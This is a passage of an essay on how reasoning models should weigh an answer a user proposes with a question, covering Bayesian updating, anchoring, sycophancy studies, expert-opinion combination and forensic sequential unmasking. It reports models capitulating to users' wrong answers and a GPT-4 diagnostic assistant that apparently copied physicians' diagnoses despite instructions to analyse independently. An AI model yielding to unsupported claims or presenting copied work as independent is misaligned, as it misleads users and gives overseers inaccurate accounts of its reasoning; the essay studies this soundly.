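# How a reasoning model should weigh a user's proposed answer before thinking it through

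## Questions that come with the user's own answer

People often include the answer they expect when they ask an AI model a question. For example, a student might paste a multiple-choice physics question into a chatbot: "A ball flies straight up. At the top of its flight, is its acceleration (A) upward, (B) zero, (C) downward and the same as at every other moment, or (D) downward but smaller than before?" Below it, the student types, "I think it's B."

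B is wrong, though plenty of physics students pick it. A model could handle the student's answer in three ways. It could count the B as evidence, since people who volunteer an answer are usually right more often than chance. The model would then start out favoring B and need the physics to outweigh that evidence. It could instead work the problem first, as though the last line were missing. Gravity is the only force on the ball (ignoring the air) and still acts at the top, so the answer is C. Only then would the model ask whether the student's B gives any reason to doubt that. Or it could treat B as a hypothesis and try to disprove it. If the acceleration at the top were zero and stayed zero, the velocity, which is also zero there, would never change. The ball would hang in the air instead of coming down, so B is wrong.

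All three routes end at C because the physics is easy enough to settle the answer. When the model's own work leaves real doubt, say after a long calculation with one shaky step, the routes can lead to different answers because each treats the user's proposed answer, B, differently.

### What the model has read before it starts thinking

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and computes each token from all the text before it. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write out its working before it replies. That working is the reasoning trace. Write $q$ for the question, $a$ for the user's answer and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ for the tokens of the trace. The probability of the whole trace is then

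$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid q, a) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid q, a, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

The model conditions every token it writes, including the first, on the user's answer $a$. If $a$ comes last in the prompt, the model processes the question first but still reads $a$ before it writes anything. An instruction to ignore $a$ leaves it in the prompt. So the sure way to learn the model's unaided answer is to run the question again with $a$ deleted.

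### Updating, anchoring and giving in

A proposed answer is any answer the user states or hints at when asking. If the user gives no argument, data or source for it, it is a bare assertion, like the student's answer of B.

Even a bare assertion can be evidence. Its strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if one answer is true than if another is. Suppose students like this one write "I think it's B" 60 percent of the time when B is right and 20 percent of the time when it is wrong, a ratio of 3. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by that ratio. If the model's own work leaves B at odds of 1 to 9, the odds should move to 3 to 9, so B rises from 10 percent to 25 percent and the model still answers C. This is warranted updating, which means moving toward a proposed answer by as much as its support justifies.

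Capitulation is moving further than that. A model that ends up at 60 percent and answers B has capitulated, and so has one that ends up at 40 percent and still answers C, although a test that reads only final answers would miss the second case. Such tests usually report an adoption rate, the share of cases in which the model's final answer becomes the proposed one. (There is a catch in the arithmetic. The starting odds of 1 to 9 have to come from work that the B has not touched. If the B already shaped the trace, multiplying by 3 counts it twice.)

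*Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) describes anchoring, a term from psychology, as a bias in which "random and uninformative starting points" systematically influence people's decisions. A user's answer is seldom random, so anchoring here has to mean that seeing the answer influences the model more than the information in it justifies. This can lead the model to capitulate even if it has no tendency to please the user.

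Sycophancy is the wider tendency of a model to fit its replies to the user's views or wishes, even when this makes them less accurate. It includes flattery about a user's poems as well as agreement about physics. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that factual sycophancy happens mostly because models, which revise their answers in response to all sorts of claims in the prompt, give too much weight to the user's unsupported claim.

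Shapira and colleagues also judge whether an update is warranted by the support available when the model answers, not by whether the new answer is true, since good evidence can point to a wrong answer and a baseless guess can be right. A model that drops well-founded work because of a stranger's unsupported claim has therefore capitulated, even if the stranger turns out to be correct. SycEval, a widely used 2025 benchmark by Fanous and colleagues, sorts changes by outcome instead. It labels a change from wrong to right "progressive" and a change from right to wrong "regressive", and counts both as sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026), a later benchmark, seems right to object that this puts yielding to pressure and accepting a valid correction under one label.

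### An answer with the question, or an objection after the reply

Much of the research on sycophancy tests whether a model gives way when a user objects to an answer it has already given. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls this kind of objection an "in-context" rebuttal, which comes third in a conversation, after the question and the model's first answer. It distinguishes this from a "preemptive" rebuttal, which arrives with the question in a single fresh message. The student's B belongs with the preemptive kind.

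Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that users pushed back on Claude in 21 percent of conversations about relationships and in 15 percent on average across other kinds of personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 18 percent of the conversations with pushback and 9 percent of those without. This comparison is observational, and people may push back more in conversations that were already going badly.

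Results about how models handle users' objections apply only partly to answers that users propose in their questions. A model can weigh an objection against the answer it has already given, but a proposed answer comes before the model has given one and can influence how it reasons. An objection also gives the model new information, since the user has read its answer and still disagrees. Some objections, such as a bare "are you sure?", don't suggest an alternative.

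People have already mistaken the effect of naming an answer for an effect of timing. SycEval reported that models gave way more often when the objection came before their answer, at 61.75 percent against 56.52 percent on its mathematics questions. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that at the two weakest of SycEval's four strengths of objection, only the early version named an answer for the model to adopt. They added a late objection that also named one. Naming an answer raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model and the task format. When both objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five model conditions, where models gave way less to the early objection by 14 to 33 points. In the other two conditions, both with Qwen3-4B, the model gave way more to the early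 objection in one, by 20 points, and showed no significant difference in the other. These are small open models that don't write a long trace before replying, so the direction of the effect in reasoning models is still unknown. The warning that timing effects vary from model to model and are easy to confuse with other effects still applies.

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) also found that arrangement matters. Models endorsed the same argument for a rival answer more often when a user gave it as a follow-up to the model's own reply than when the model was asked to judge the two side by side. Neither arrangement quite matches the student's case.

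### The forms a proposed answer takes

In the simplest case, the user writes "I think it's B." From this the model can learn which answer the user picked and, through the wording, how firmly. The wording matters a good deal. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) took 40 debatable yes-or-no questions and rewrote each as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe...") and a conviction ("I am convinced..."), keeping the content the same. They put every version to three models and had two of those models grade all the replies for sycophancy. Replies to the original questions showed almost none. Statements drew more, beliefs more still, and convictions the most. Because the questions had no clear answers, the grades measure flattery and easy agreement but don't measure whether anyone ended up with a false belief.

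The student might add a reason that the model can check, such as "B, because the ball stops at the top." The ball does stop for an instant, but this doesn't support B, because an object with no velocity at a given moment can still be accelerating. A model can make the mistake of treating any reason as a good one. Kim and Khashabi found that models accepted a challenge more readily when it came with detailed reasoning, even when the reasoning led to a wrong conclusion.

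Users may also submit a full worked solution and ask whether it is right. For example, a student pastes in half a page arguing that acceleration at the top of a trajectory is zero because velocity there is zero and acceleration is the rate of change of velocity. The model can still solve the problem separately and compare, but it has to consider the student's solution at some point in order to check it. A useful reply also has to identify the faulty step, which here is the inference from zero velocity to zero acceleration.

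Sometimes the user offers an observation, such as "I taped my phone inside the ball and its accelerometer read zero at the top." This is quite likely true, and the model could not have learned it by reasoning. The model should probably believe the report and still reject B, because a phone's accelerometer reads about zero throughout free fall, including on the way up and on the way down. Observations often deserve more weight than opinions, and models do give them more. Shapira and colleagues compared a lookup tool that returned a wrong answer directly to the model with a user who reported that the tool had returned it. The user's report moved most models nearly as much as the tool's output did. A model that relies on such a report depends on the user's honesty and accuracy, and it cannot inspect the tool.

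A leading question assumes an answer without stating it as an opinion. "Why is the acceleration zero at the top?" takes for granted that the acceleration is zero. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims from health, science and general knowledge into questions at five strengths. These ranged from neutral, through a tentative belief and a flat assumption, to a demand for an article with citations supporting the claim. Averaged over the five strengths, reasoning models of late 2025 failed to challenge between 26 and 42 percent of the false claims. At the strongest level, the range was 37 to 70 percent. Dubois and colleagues used open questions, which ask whether a claim is true instead of assuming it. Together, the two results suggest that phrasing a claim as a question does not by itself ensure that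 a model will challenge it if it is false.

### How often people do it

The best evidence comes from people asking other people for advice. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, studied requests for a number, such as how long a project will take or how much to put down on a car. Across natural and laboratory samples, 20 to 50 percent of advice seekers included their own figure. One natural sample came from a personal-finance forum on Reddit, where 30 to 40 percent of more than 800 posts included one, according to RealKM's *How to avoid anchors and get truly independent advice* (2025).

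In five preregistered studies (the researchers fixed their hypotheses and analyses in advance) with 6,981 participants, Reif and colleagues found that people add a figure more often when they want to look capable and hard-working, and less often when they want to avoid influencing the adviser's judgment. Adding a figure does make a better impression. *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (2025), by the same researchers, reports two more preregistered studies with 2,109 participants, in which people who had thought harder about a decision before asking were more likely to share their own conclusion. The first cause may not carry over to chatbots, since few people need to impress one. But an answer already on someone's mind is as easy to include in a prompt as in an email, and if so, some of the people who propose answers will be the ones who prepared most.

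When a seeker states a guess in the question, averaging that guess with the adviser's answer can help less. Suppose a project will really take 12 weeks. The seeker guesses 8, and a colleague who hears only the open question would guess 14. Their average is 11, closer than either guess. Now suppose the seeker asks, "Do you think 8 weeks is enough?", and the colleague moves halfway toward 8 and replies 11. That is better advice than 14, but the average is now 9.5, because the seeker's 8 counts once on its own and again inside the colleague's 11. In general, if two estimates are equally good and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the error variance of their average is $(1+\rho)/2$ times that of one estimate alone. Averaging therefore halves the variance if the errors are independent and leaves it unchanged if they are identical. Reif and colleagues found that seekers who included a figure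 gained less from averaging, because they and their advisers now shared sources of error. The student with the physics question has a cruder version of the same problem. If the model replies "B" because the student wrote B, the student gets a second opinion that partly repeats the first.

People seeking advice can say they have worked out an estimate without revealing the number. As Roberto (2025) recounts in *How to Ask for Advice (and Why Many Ask Incorrectly)*, this may impress the adviser about as much as sharing the number, without the bias. But it requires some awareness of how they word their questions. In research on web searches reported by Scientific American, people tended to use narrow search terms that matched what they already believed, and generally fewer than 10 percent did so knowingly. The pattern was the same when they used ChatGPT.

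The closest thing to a count for chatbots covers only questions about medical treatment. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 real health conversations from two public datasets and looked for leading questions, in which users asked whether a particular drug would work for their condition rather than which drug would be best. These made up about 23 percent of the messages seeking a treatment and appeared in about 33 percent of the conversations with at least one treatment-seeking message. The figures are rough because a language model did the labelling (a human check of 100 labels found 88 correct), the conversations are all in English, and some are years old. They fall within the range that Reif and colleagues found between people. Two clinicians then read 75 of the leading questions. Both judged the proposed treatment inappropriate in 18 cases, and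 only one did in another 18. In the remaining 39, a little over half, neither clinician found fault with the proposed treatment.

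## The case for counting the user's answer as evidence from the start

The case for counting a user's answer as evidence from the start is that the user may know something relevant. Someone who asks whether a particular drug would help may have taken it before or heard about it from a doctor, and a model that disregards the suggestion loses that information. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), a framework for measuring sycophancy with probabilities, also starts from the premise that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence.

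### Why an ideal reasoner uses free information

Suppose someone draws a card from an ordinary pack and lays it face down. The chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3 in 13. Then you notice a small mark on the back, and you know that only 1 in 5 marked cards is a jack, queen or king. You would now bet using 1 in 5, although 3 in 13 is still correct for anyone who hasn't noticed the mark. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson used this example in 1931 to ask why people prefer probabilities that take in more evidence. Hosiasson, Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage all worked out answers before I. J. Good published the best-known one in 1967, as Torsell recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024).

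Good considered a reasoner that has to choose an act without knowing which of several hypotheses is true. Write $u_{ij}$ for the value of act $j$ if hypothesis $H_i$ is true. Choosing at once is worth

$$\max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

The reasoner could instead make a free observation, with possible results $E_1, E_2, \dots$, and choose afterwards. Before it looks, this plan is worth

$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

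Under each hypothesis the probabilities of the results add up to 1, so the value of choosing at once also equals $\max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k \mid H_i)u_{ij}$. The values of the two plans now differ only in where the maximum appears. Picking the best act for each result separately can't do worse than picking one act for all results, because the reasoner can pick that same act every time. Looking first is therefore worth at least as much as choosing at once, and it is worth more unless a single act is best for every result.

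A user's answer is already in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to decide whether to collect it. Good addressed this kind of case by counting the act of consulting evidence you already hold as an observation. If this takes almost no effort, his theorem supports doing it and using what you find.

The theorem assumes that the reasoner maximizes expected value and updates by Bayes' rule, that the observation is free, and that observing doesn't change the facts that determine the outcome. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" because it fails when such assumptions fail. The last two assumptions hold well enough for the student's physics question, since reading one more line takes the model almost no compute and typing "B" doesn't change the correct answer.

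The assumption about Bayes' rule is much less safe. If a model is right 60 percent of the time on its own but adopts every answer a user proposes, its accuracy falls to 40 percent with users who are right 40 percent of the time. So the theorem supports using the user's answer well, but it doesn't show that a model that uses the answer badly benefits from reading it.

Ignoring users altogether probably has drawbacks for an imperfect model too, though it might seem safer. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models switched to an answer when the user endorsed it and when a source described as reliable did. In half of the cases, the endorsed answer was right and the model's own was wrong. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21 percent of the time and the reliable source 27 percent, while Claude Sonnet 5 followed the user 78 percent of the time and the reliable source 98 percent. Opus's lower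 rates may just reflect a general tendency to keep its answers. But when the researchers added instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user, models also followed the reliable sources less often.

### A four-option question, worked through

If $a$ is the event that the user proposes B, Bayes' rule in terms of odds is

$$\frac{P(B \mid a)}{P(A \mid a)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(a \mid B)}{P(a \mid A)}.$$

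The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the model's own work on a four-option question leaves it with probabilities of 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B, and 0.1 each for C and D. The user says B. Let $r$ be the probability that this user is right, and suppose that the user, when wrong, is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options. The user then says B with probability $r$ if B is true and with probability $(1-r)/3$ if any other option is true. The likelihood ratio for B against each rival is

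$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

At $r = 0.7$ the ratio is 7. Multiplying B's 0.2 by 7 gives 1.4, and the other three options stay at 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. Dividing each number by their sum, 2.2, gives probabilities of about 0.64 for B and 0.27 for A. The same steps give the other rows of this table.

| Chance the user is right ($r$) | Likelihood ratio for B | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
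| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A user who is right a quarter of the time does no better than guessing, so nothing changes. A user who does worse than that gives the model a reason to move away from B. At $r = 0.5$ A and B tie, and above that the model should answer B, even though its own work favored A by three to one. (How to set $r$ for a particular person is a hard question of its own.)

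The model's own confidence matters as much as $r$ does. If the model had given A a probability of 0.95 and B 0.02 after its own work, B would need a ratio above 47.5 to overtake A, and the user would have to be correct about 94 percent of the time.

The same numbers illustrate Good's theorem. Suppose the model's probabilities are accurate, so that it is right 60 percent of the time when it answers A, and the user is also right 60 percent of the time. If the model correctly combines its probabilities with the user's answer, it will switch to B when the user says B and otherwise stay with A. It will then be right 64 percent of the time, more often than either of them alone. If the user is right only half the time, no answer from the user makes another option better than A, so the gain is zero.

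All of this depends on the user's errors being spread evenly across the wrong answers, and often they aren't. The physics student's answer was a popular mistake. Suppose B in the worked example is also a common misconception, which users state 40 percent of the time when A is true. If users say B half the time when B is true, the likelihood ratio of B to A is only $0.5/0.4 = 1.25$. The odds of A over B fall from 3 to 2.4, so A is still more than twice as likely as B.

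The user's answer of B can even raise the probability of A, by counting mostly against C and D. If users say B one time in six when C or D is true, as before, then A ends at 0.64, slightly above where it started, and B ends at 0.27. So a model needs to know how often people choose this particular answer when it is wrong, which it can't work out from their overall accuracy.

### When agreement should raise confidence

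Now suppose the user says A, the option the model already prefers. At $r = 0.5$, with the user's errors spread evenly over the other options, A's weight rises from 0.6 to 1.8 against a total of 0.4 for the rest, which gives A a probability of about 0.82. The model's judgment and the user's answer together justify more confidence in A than either does alone. Averaging 0.6 and 0.5 would have lowered the model's confidence even though the user agreed with it.

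Decision theorists worked out much of this for people who consult experts. *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (Morris, 1974) presented the first consistently Bayesian theory of the problem. A follow-up, *Combining Expert Judgments*, proved that a decision maker should multiply their own probability for each outcome by a calibrated expert's, then rescale the products so that they add up to 1. An expert is calibrated if the things they call 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time.

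Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, defend a simple version of this rule. If you give a claim probability $p$ and someone else gives it $q$, the combined probability is

$$\frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)},$$

which amounts to multiplying your odds by theirs. They apply it to an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor is 97 percent sure of a drug dose, and an equally qualified colleague who worked it out separately is 96 percent sure. An average would make the doctor slightly less confident. The rule gives 99.8 percent, because it is very unlikely that both of them got the same dose by mistake. When two friends are each 60 percent sure that Montevideo is the capital of Uruguay, the rule takes them to 69 percent. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains the appeal of multiplying: for opinions about objective chances,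 it in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own.

Agreement justifies this boost only if the other person is more likely to report that opinion when the claim is true than when it is false, given everything you already know. Easwaran and colleagues show how shared background can remove the boost. It is sunny in Southern California about 80 percent of the time. If two friends who both know this each put the chance of sun on Saturday at 80 percent, neither learns anything from the other, so both should stay at 80. If each has also checked a separate forecast and moved to 90, their agreement is evidence of sun. Multiplying their odds and dividing out their shared background gives about 95 percent. Multiplying the odds without that correction would give nearly 99, because it counts the climate twice.

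People who share all of their evidence can still learn from each other. When two diners split the same bill, each can make an arithmetic mistake that the other doesn't. Easwaran and colleagues conclude that the diners' separate calculations count as independent, although both worked from the same figures. A model and a user working on the same physics problem are in a similar position if the problem has a definite answer.

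Shared evidence that doesn't settle the question is different. Easwaran and colleagues imagine two meteorologists with the same data, which support either a 60 percent or a 40 percent chance of rain. Each is 75 percent sure that 60 is the right reading, so each estimates a 55 percent chance of rain. After comparing notes, they should both be 90 percent sure of that reading, which raises their estimate to 58 percent. Agreement from more colleagues could bring the estimate closer to 60 percent, but not above it.

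Deferring to someone else's answer is sometimes right. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent combination of experts' opinions*, define an expert as someone who shares your view of the world but knows more, so that you would adopt their opinion as your own. Hearing from one such expert shouldn't make you more confident than the expert is, but hearing from two who agree can. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, someone who is 70 percent confident hears from two experts who each independently gathered more evidence and reached 80 percent. That person should become about 87 percent confident. Few chatbot users are experts in this sense, since the model usually knows things they don't, so the model has to combine their answers with its own work.

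### When the same evidence counts twice

Multiplying odds goes wrong when the opinions have a common source. In another of Easwaran and colleagues' examples, you are 80 percent sure of something and two friends are each 60 percent sure. Combining all three gives 90 percent. But suppose the friends talk to each other first and each moves up to 69 percent. If you then treat their new opinions as independent, you get 95 percent, because you have counted each friend's original opinion twice.

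The correct likelihood ratio for a user's answer therefore depends on the model's own result. Call that result $m$. The ratio to use is

$$\frac{P(a \mid B, m)}{P(a \mid A, m)}.$$

If the user and the model tend to make the same mistakes, the user is likely to say B when the model wrongly leans toward B. The likelihood ratio then falls toward 1, and the user's agreement is only weak evidence for B. This can happen when both learned from a textbook that contains the error. The model may also assign B some probability because many students in its training data said B, in which case another student saying B adds little to the evidence already counted.

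The problem is worst when the user got the answer from another AI system. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent that random errors would give. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

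Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, showed that a group of dependent experts is worth only as much as some smaller (or at best equal) number of independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this effect by having GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge pairs of responses. The models' errors had an average correlation of $\rho = 0.56$, so by the formula $n/(1 + (n-1)\rho)$, the three together provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

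A rough calculation shows how much correlated errors weaken the evidence from a user's agreement. Suppose a model and the AI system that the user consulted each get 70 percent of four-option questions right, and they give the same answer. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, that answer would be right 94 percent of the time. If they pick the same wrong answer in 60 percent of the cases where both are wrong, the probability falls to 90 percent. If they also tend to be wrong on the same questions, with the correlation that Hossain and colleagues found, it falls to about 83 percent. Agreement still raises the probability above 70 percent, but a model that assumed independent errors would greatly overestimate it.

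In a long conversation the second source may be the model itself, as when a user reads its reply to a question and comes back the next day with "I'm fairly sure it's B." Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, studied how one observation can return to a model as several reports after people quote and summarize it. They trained two small models to use a record of where each report came from. Compared with ordinary training on the task, this cut the drift in the models' log-odds after eight rounds of relaying by about 90 percent. But the method needs that record, which a user who types "I think it's B" doesn't supply.

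The evidence is mixed on whether people who reach answers on their own make the same errors as models. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people and models had trouble with the same everyday problems. Both could work out when a bowl of soup would get warmer, but did worse when the soup was on a table getting colder. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), a study of Japanese quiz questions, found different patterns of error. On one question, 67 percent of people correctly answered "lantern", while GPT-4o often said "torch". Users' answers help a model most on questions like this one, where people seldom make the model's mistake.

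### Where the starting probabilities come from

The worked example began with the model's own probabilities, 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B. The main objection to this approach is that a model that reads "I think it's B" before it writes anything may never have had probabilities of its own.

An ideal reasoner could triple the odds of B at the outset and work through the physics afterwards, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. This holds as long as the work contributes only what it would have if the user hadn't proposed B. If the model would have put the odds of B to A at 1 to 3 without seeing B, tripling them makes them even. But if seeing B leads the model to skip a check that would have counted against it, the work might yield 2 to 3 instead. Tripling then gives odds of 2 to 1 in favor of B, and the model has no record of the 1 to 3 it should have started from.

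The other number in the calculation is also uncertain. Shapira and colleagues point out that in ordinary conversation, we usually don't know the model's initial confidence or how informative the source is. They use Bayes' rule to judge updates, without assuming that models follow it. Easwaran and colleagues note that people have the same difficulty, since if you have just met a professor from a distant university, you can't have had expectations about that professor's opinions.

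Defenders of counting the answer can reply that even a rough prior is usable, and that a developer could estimate one by checking how often the model is right on similar questions when no one proposes an answer. Or the developer could measure the bias that comes from seeing a proposed answer and remove it. Easwaran and colleagues describe a similar correction for a basketball fan who is always too hopeful about the home team. They treat a forecast of 60 percent from the fan as neutral, and count only higher or lower forecasts as evidence. If tests showed that seeing a proposed answer doubles the odds the model gives it, on average, the model could halve those odds before giving the user's answer its proper weight.

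These estimates are right only on average. An average doubling could come from a model that ignores the proposed answer on half of the questions and quadruples that answer's odds on the other half. Halving the odds would then be wrong on every question, overcorrecting where the model ignored the proposed answer and undercorrecting on the rest.

Atwell and colleagues get an estimate for the individual question by asking the model how likely an outcome is, with nobody's opinion in the prompt. They compare the model's stated probabilities with known outcomes to correct for over- or underconfidence. They then correct its later estimates too, because these would otherwise be inconsistent with the corrected prior. This is the most convincing form of the reply, but it requires the model to consider the question without the user's answer after all.

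## The case for solving the problem before considering the user's answer

To weigh a user's answer properly, a model needs to know what it would have concluded without it. The model can find this out by solving the problem first, recording the result, and then considering the user's answer as evidence. The delay wouldn't hurt an ideal reasoner, and if seeing an answer changes how a model works through a problem, solving it first gives the model a result that the answer hasn't influenced.

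Solving the problem first also makes the model's agreement more useful to the user. People who ask for a second opinion usually want to know whether someone else would reach the same conclusion, and they learn little from agreement if the other party was going to agree anyway. Suppose a user gets half of a set of four-option questions right and a model gets 70 percent right, with independent errors spread evenly over the wrong options. When the two agree, they are right 88 percent of the time. If the model instead copies the user on a random half of the questions and works independently on the rest, they are right only 61 percent of the time when they agree. The user can't tell the two cases apart, because the reply is "Yes, it's B" in both. Copying also lowers the model's own accuracy, from 70 to 60 percent, but that drop is much smaller.

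This argument holds even if models only sometimes copy the user's answer, as long as a model can't tell how much an answer it has read is affecting its work. The model then can't correct for the influence, but it or its developer may still be able to control when the influence begins.

### Christensen's independence principle

Philosophers debate how you should respond when someone equally capable disagrees with you. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen defends a principle he calls Independence, under which you shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind your initial belief when you assess another person's belief to decide whether to change yours.

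Christensen's main example is a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good track records work out their equal shares in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. The first can't reason, "It's $43, so she has slipped up, so I can ignore her," because that relies on the calculation in dispute. Christensen thinks the first friend should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely.

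You may still use facts about how you reasoned. Suppose you got $43 on paper and checked it several times with a calculator, and your friend says she did the same and got $45. People who check this carefully almost never disagree, so something strange has happened. One of you may be joking or drunk. You can rule that out more confidently for yourself than for her, so you can reasonably stick with $43. Christensen points out that you could have planned this response before you saw the bill.

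Christensen applies Independence to people who have already formed a belief when they learn of a disagreement, so the principle assumes an unaided answer already exists and doesn't itself require solving first. Under Independence, a model that has worked out C also shouldn't conclude from C alone that a user who says B is unreliable.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that setting your reasoning aside in this way discards evidence. His target is the view that equally capable people who disagree should split the difference. Suppose two people have the same evidence, which makes a hypothesis 20 percent likely. One reads it correctly and says 20, while the other misreads it and says 80. If they split the difference, both end up at 50, whatever the evidence supported. Two people who both misread their evidence fare worse. If it supports 30 percent and they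 say 70 and 90, they will settle on 80.

Kelly's alternative is to count the original evidence as well as the opinions. A mathematician with a sound proof should lose some confidence when a colleague rejects it, but the proof still counts for a great deal. If a friend says each diner owes $450, you can dismiss the answer because you know it is more than the whole bill. Kelly rejects Independence by name in another essay, listed among his *Online Papers*.

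Christensen replies that Independence only covers how to respond to one piece of evidence, the disagreement. The person who said 80 had good reason to go down to 20 all along, and is still making a mistake at 50. In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen adds that you set aside a route of reasoning, and that the evidence itself stays available for other uses. If you know that your friend is bad at sums with 7s, and the bill has three 7s, you can use the figures on the bill to doubt her answer, but not by adding them up again and pointing to your total.

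I think Kelly's objection matters most for what a model should keep from its own work. If it compares only its answer with the student's, C and B are like $43 and $45, two answers with no reasons attached. If it also keeps its working, it can see that a ball with no velocity and no acceleration would hang in the air, which is a much stronger reason to choose C than the answer alone. But the objection doesn't count against solving first, because Kelly himself says that opinions are weaker evidence when people form them less independently. Someone who believes something because their teacher does adds nothing to the evidence of the teacher's belief, and a model that says B because the user did likewise adds nothing to the evidence of the user's answer.

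### How forensic examiners delay the suspect's material

Forensic examiners often compare a mark from a crime scene with a sample from a suspect. An examiner who studies the suspect's fingerprint first may start to find its features in a smudged print from the scene. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) describes a procedure against this called linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner analyzes and documents the print from the scene before seeing the suspect's. *Context Management Toolbox* (2015), a letter to the *Journal of Forensic Sciences*, proposed the procedure. An expanded version covers other expert judgments and puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. In an example from *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a handwriting expert examines the questioned document before looking at the suspect's handwriting.

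The FBI moved toward this kind of order partly because it had wrongly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Government inspectors found that circular reasoning had played a role. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review in which 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines showed an influence of confirmation bias. That is good evidence that examiners need some protection from bias, but it doesn't establish how well sequential unmasking protects them.

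Dror applies the same idea to hypotheses, which resemble a user's proposed answer. Crime-scene investigators often hear the police's theory before they arrive. Dror recommends that they form their own theory from the scene before hearing and considering the police's. In his view, trying hard to be fair is no substitute, because willpower doesn't remove this sort of bias and may even strengthen it.

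He also warns of double counting in court. Knowing that an eyewitness has identified the suspect may sway a DNA examiner's reading of an ambiguous sample. The court then counts the identification twice, once in the eyewitness's testimony and once through the DNA report.

In a laboratory, a colleague can hold back the suspect's print until the examiner has finished. A chatbot user usually sends the question and the proposed answer together, so either the model has to work as though it hadn't read the answer, or other software has to hold the answer back.

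### Telling the model to solve first

The simplest method is to instruct the model to solve the problem itself before judging the user's answer. OpenAI's 2023 prompting guide recommended this to developers who wanted a model to check a student's solution, with the model comparing the two solutions after working out its own. The instruction takes a sentence or two and no extra software, but the student's solution stays in the prompt and can still influence the model's.

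Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) ended up testing such an instruction in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, although their main interest was how doctors and AI should work together. They built a diagnostic assistant by giving GPT-4 a long set of standing instructions. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, then worked through up to six written cases in an hour.

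In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted each case into the AI and could read its analysis before giving their own. In the clinician-first group, 43 physicians first answered on their own, using conventional resources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its analysis, and could revise their answers. Two physicians graded each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing where it came from. The scale covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

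| Who produced the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then clinician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75 percent comes from the clinician-first group's answers before they saw the AI's, so there was no separate control group. The paper's abstract gives 90 percent for the AI alone, which seems to be the median, 89.5, rounded up. Both ways of using the AI beat conventional resources. The 3-point gap between the two AI groups wasn't statistically significant, but the researchers had planned the trial to detect a gap of about 10 points. The AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps alone. Since the AI by itself outscored the unaided clinicians, those who saw its analysis first may have done well just by following it. The result might be different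 with users who know more than the model.

The AI had standing instructions to conduct its "independent analysis" before considering anything the physician had written. The researcher who ran the sessions saw signs in the transcripts that it wasn't doing this. After the trial, the team drew 29 encounters at random from each group, all from the same two cases, and had GPT-4o judge which of a clinician's three diagnoses also appeared in the AI's list. The AI's supposedly independent list included all three in 48 percent of encounters in the clinician-first group and 3 percent in the AI-first group. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 percent.

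### How much of the overlap is anchoring?

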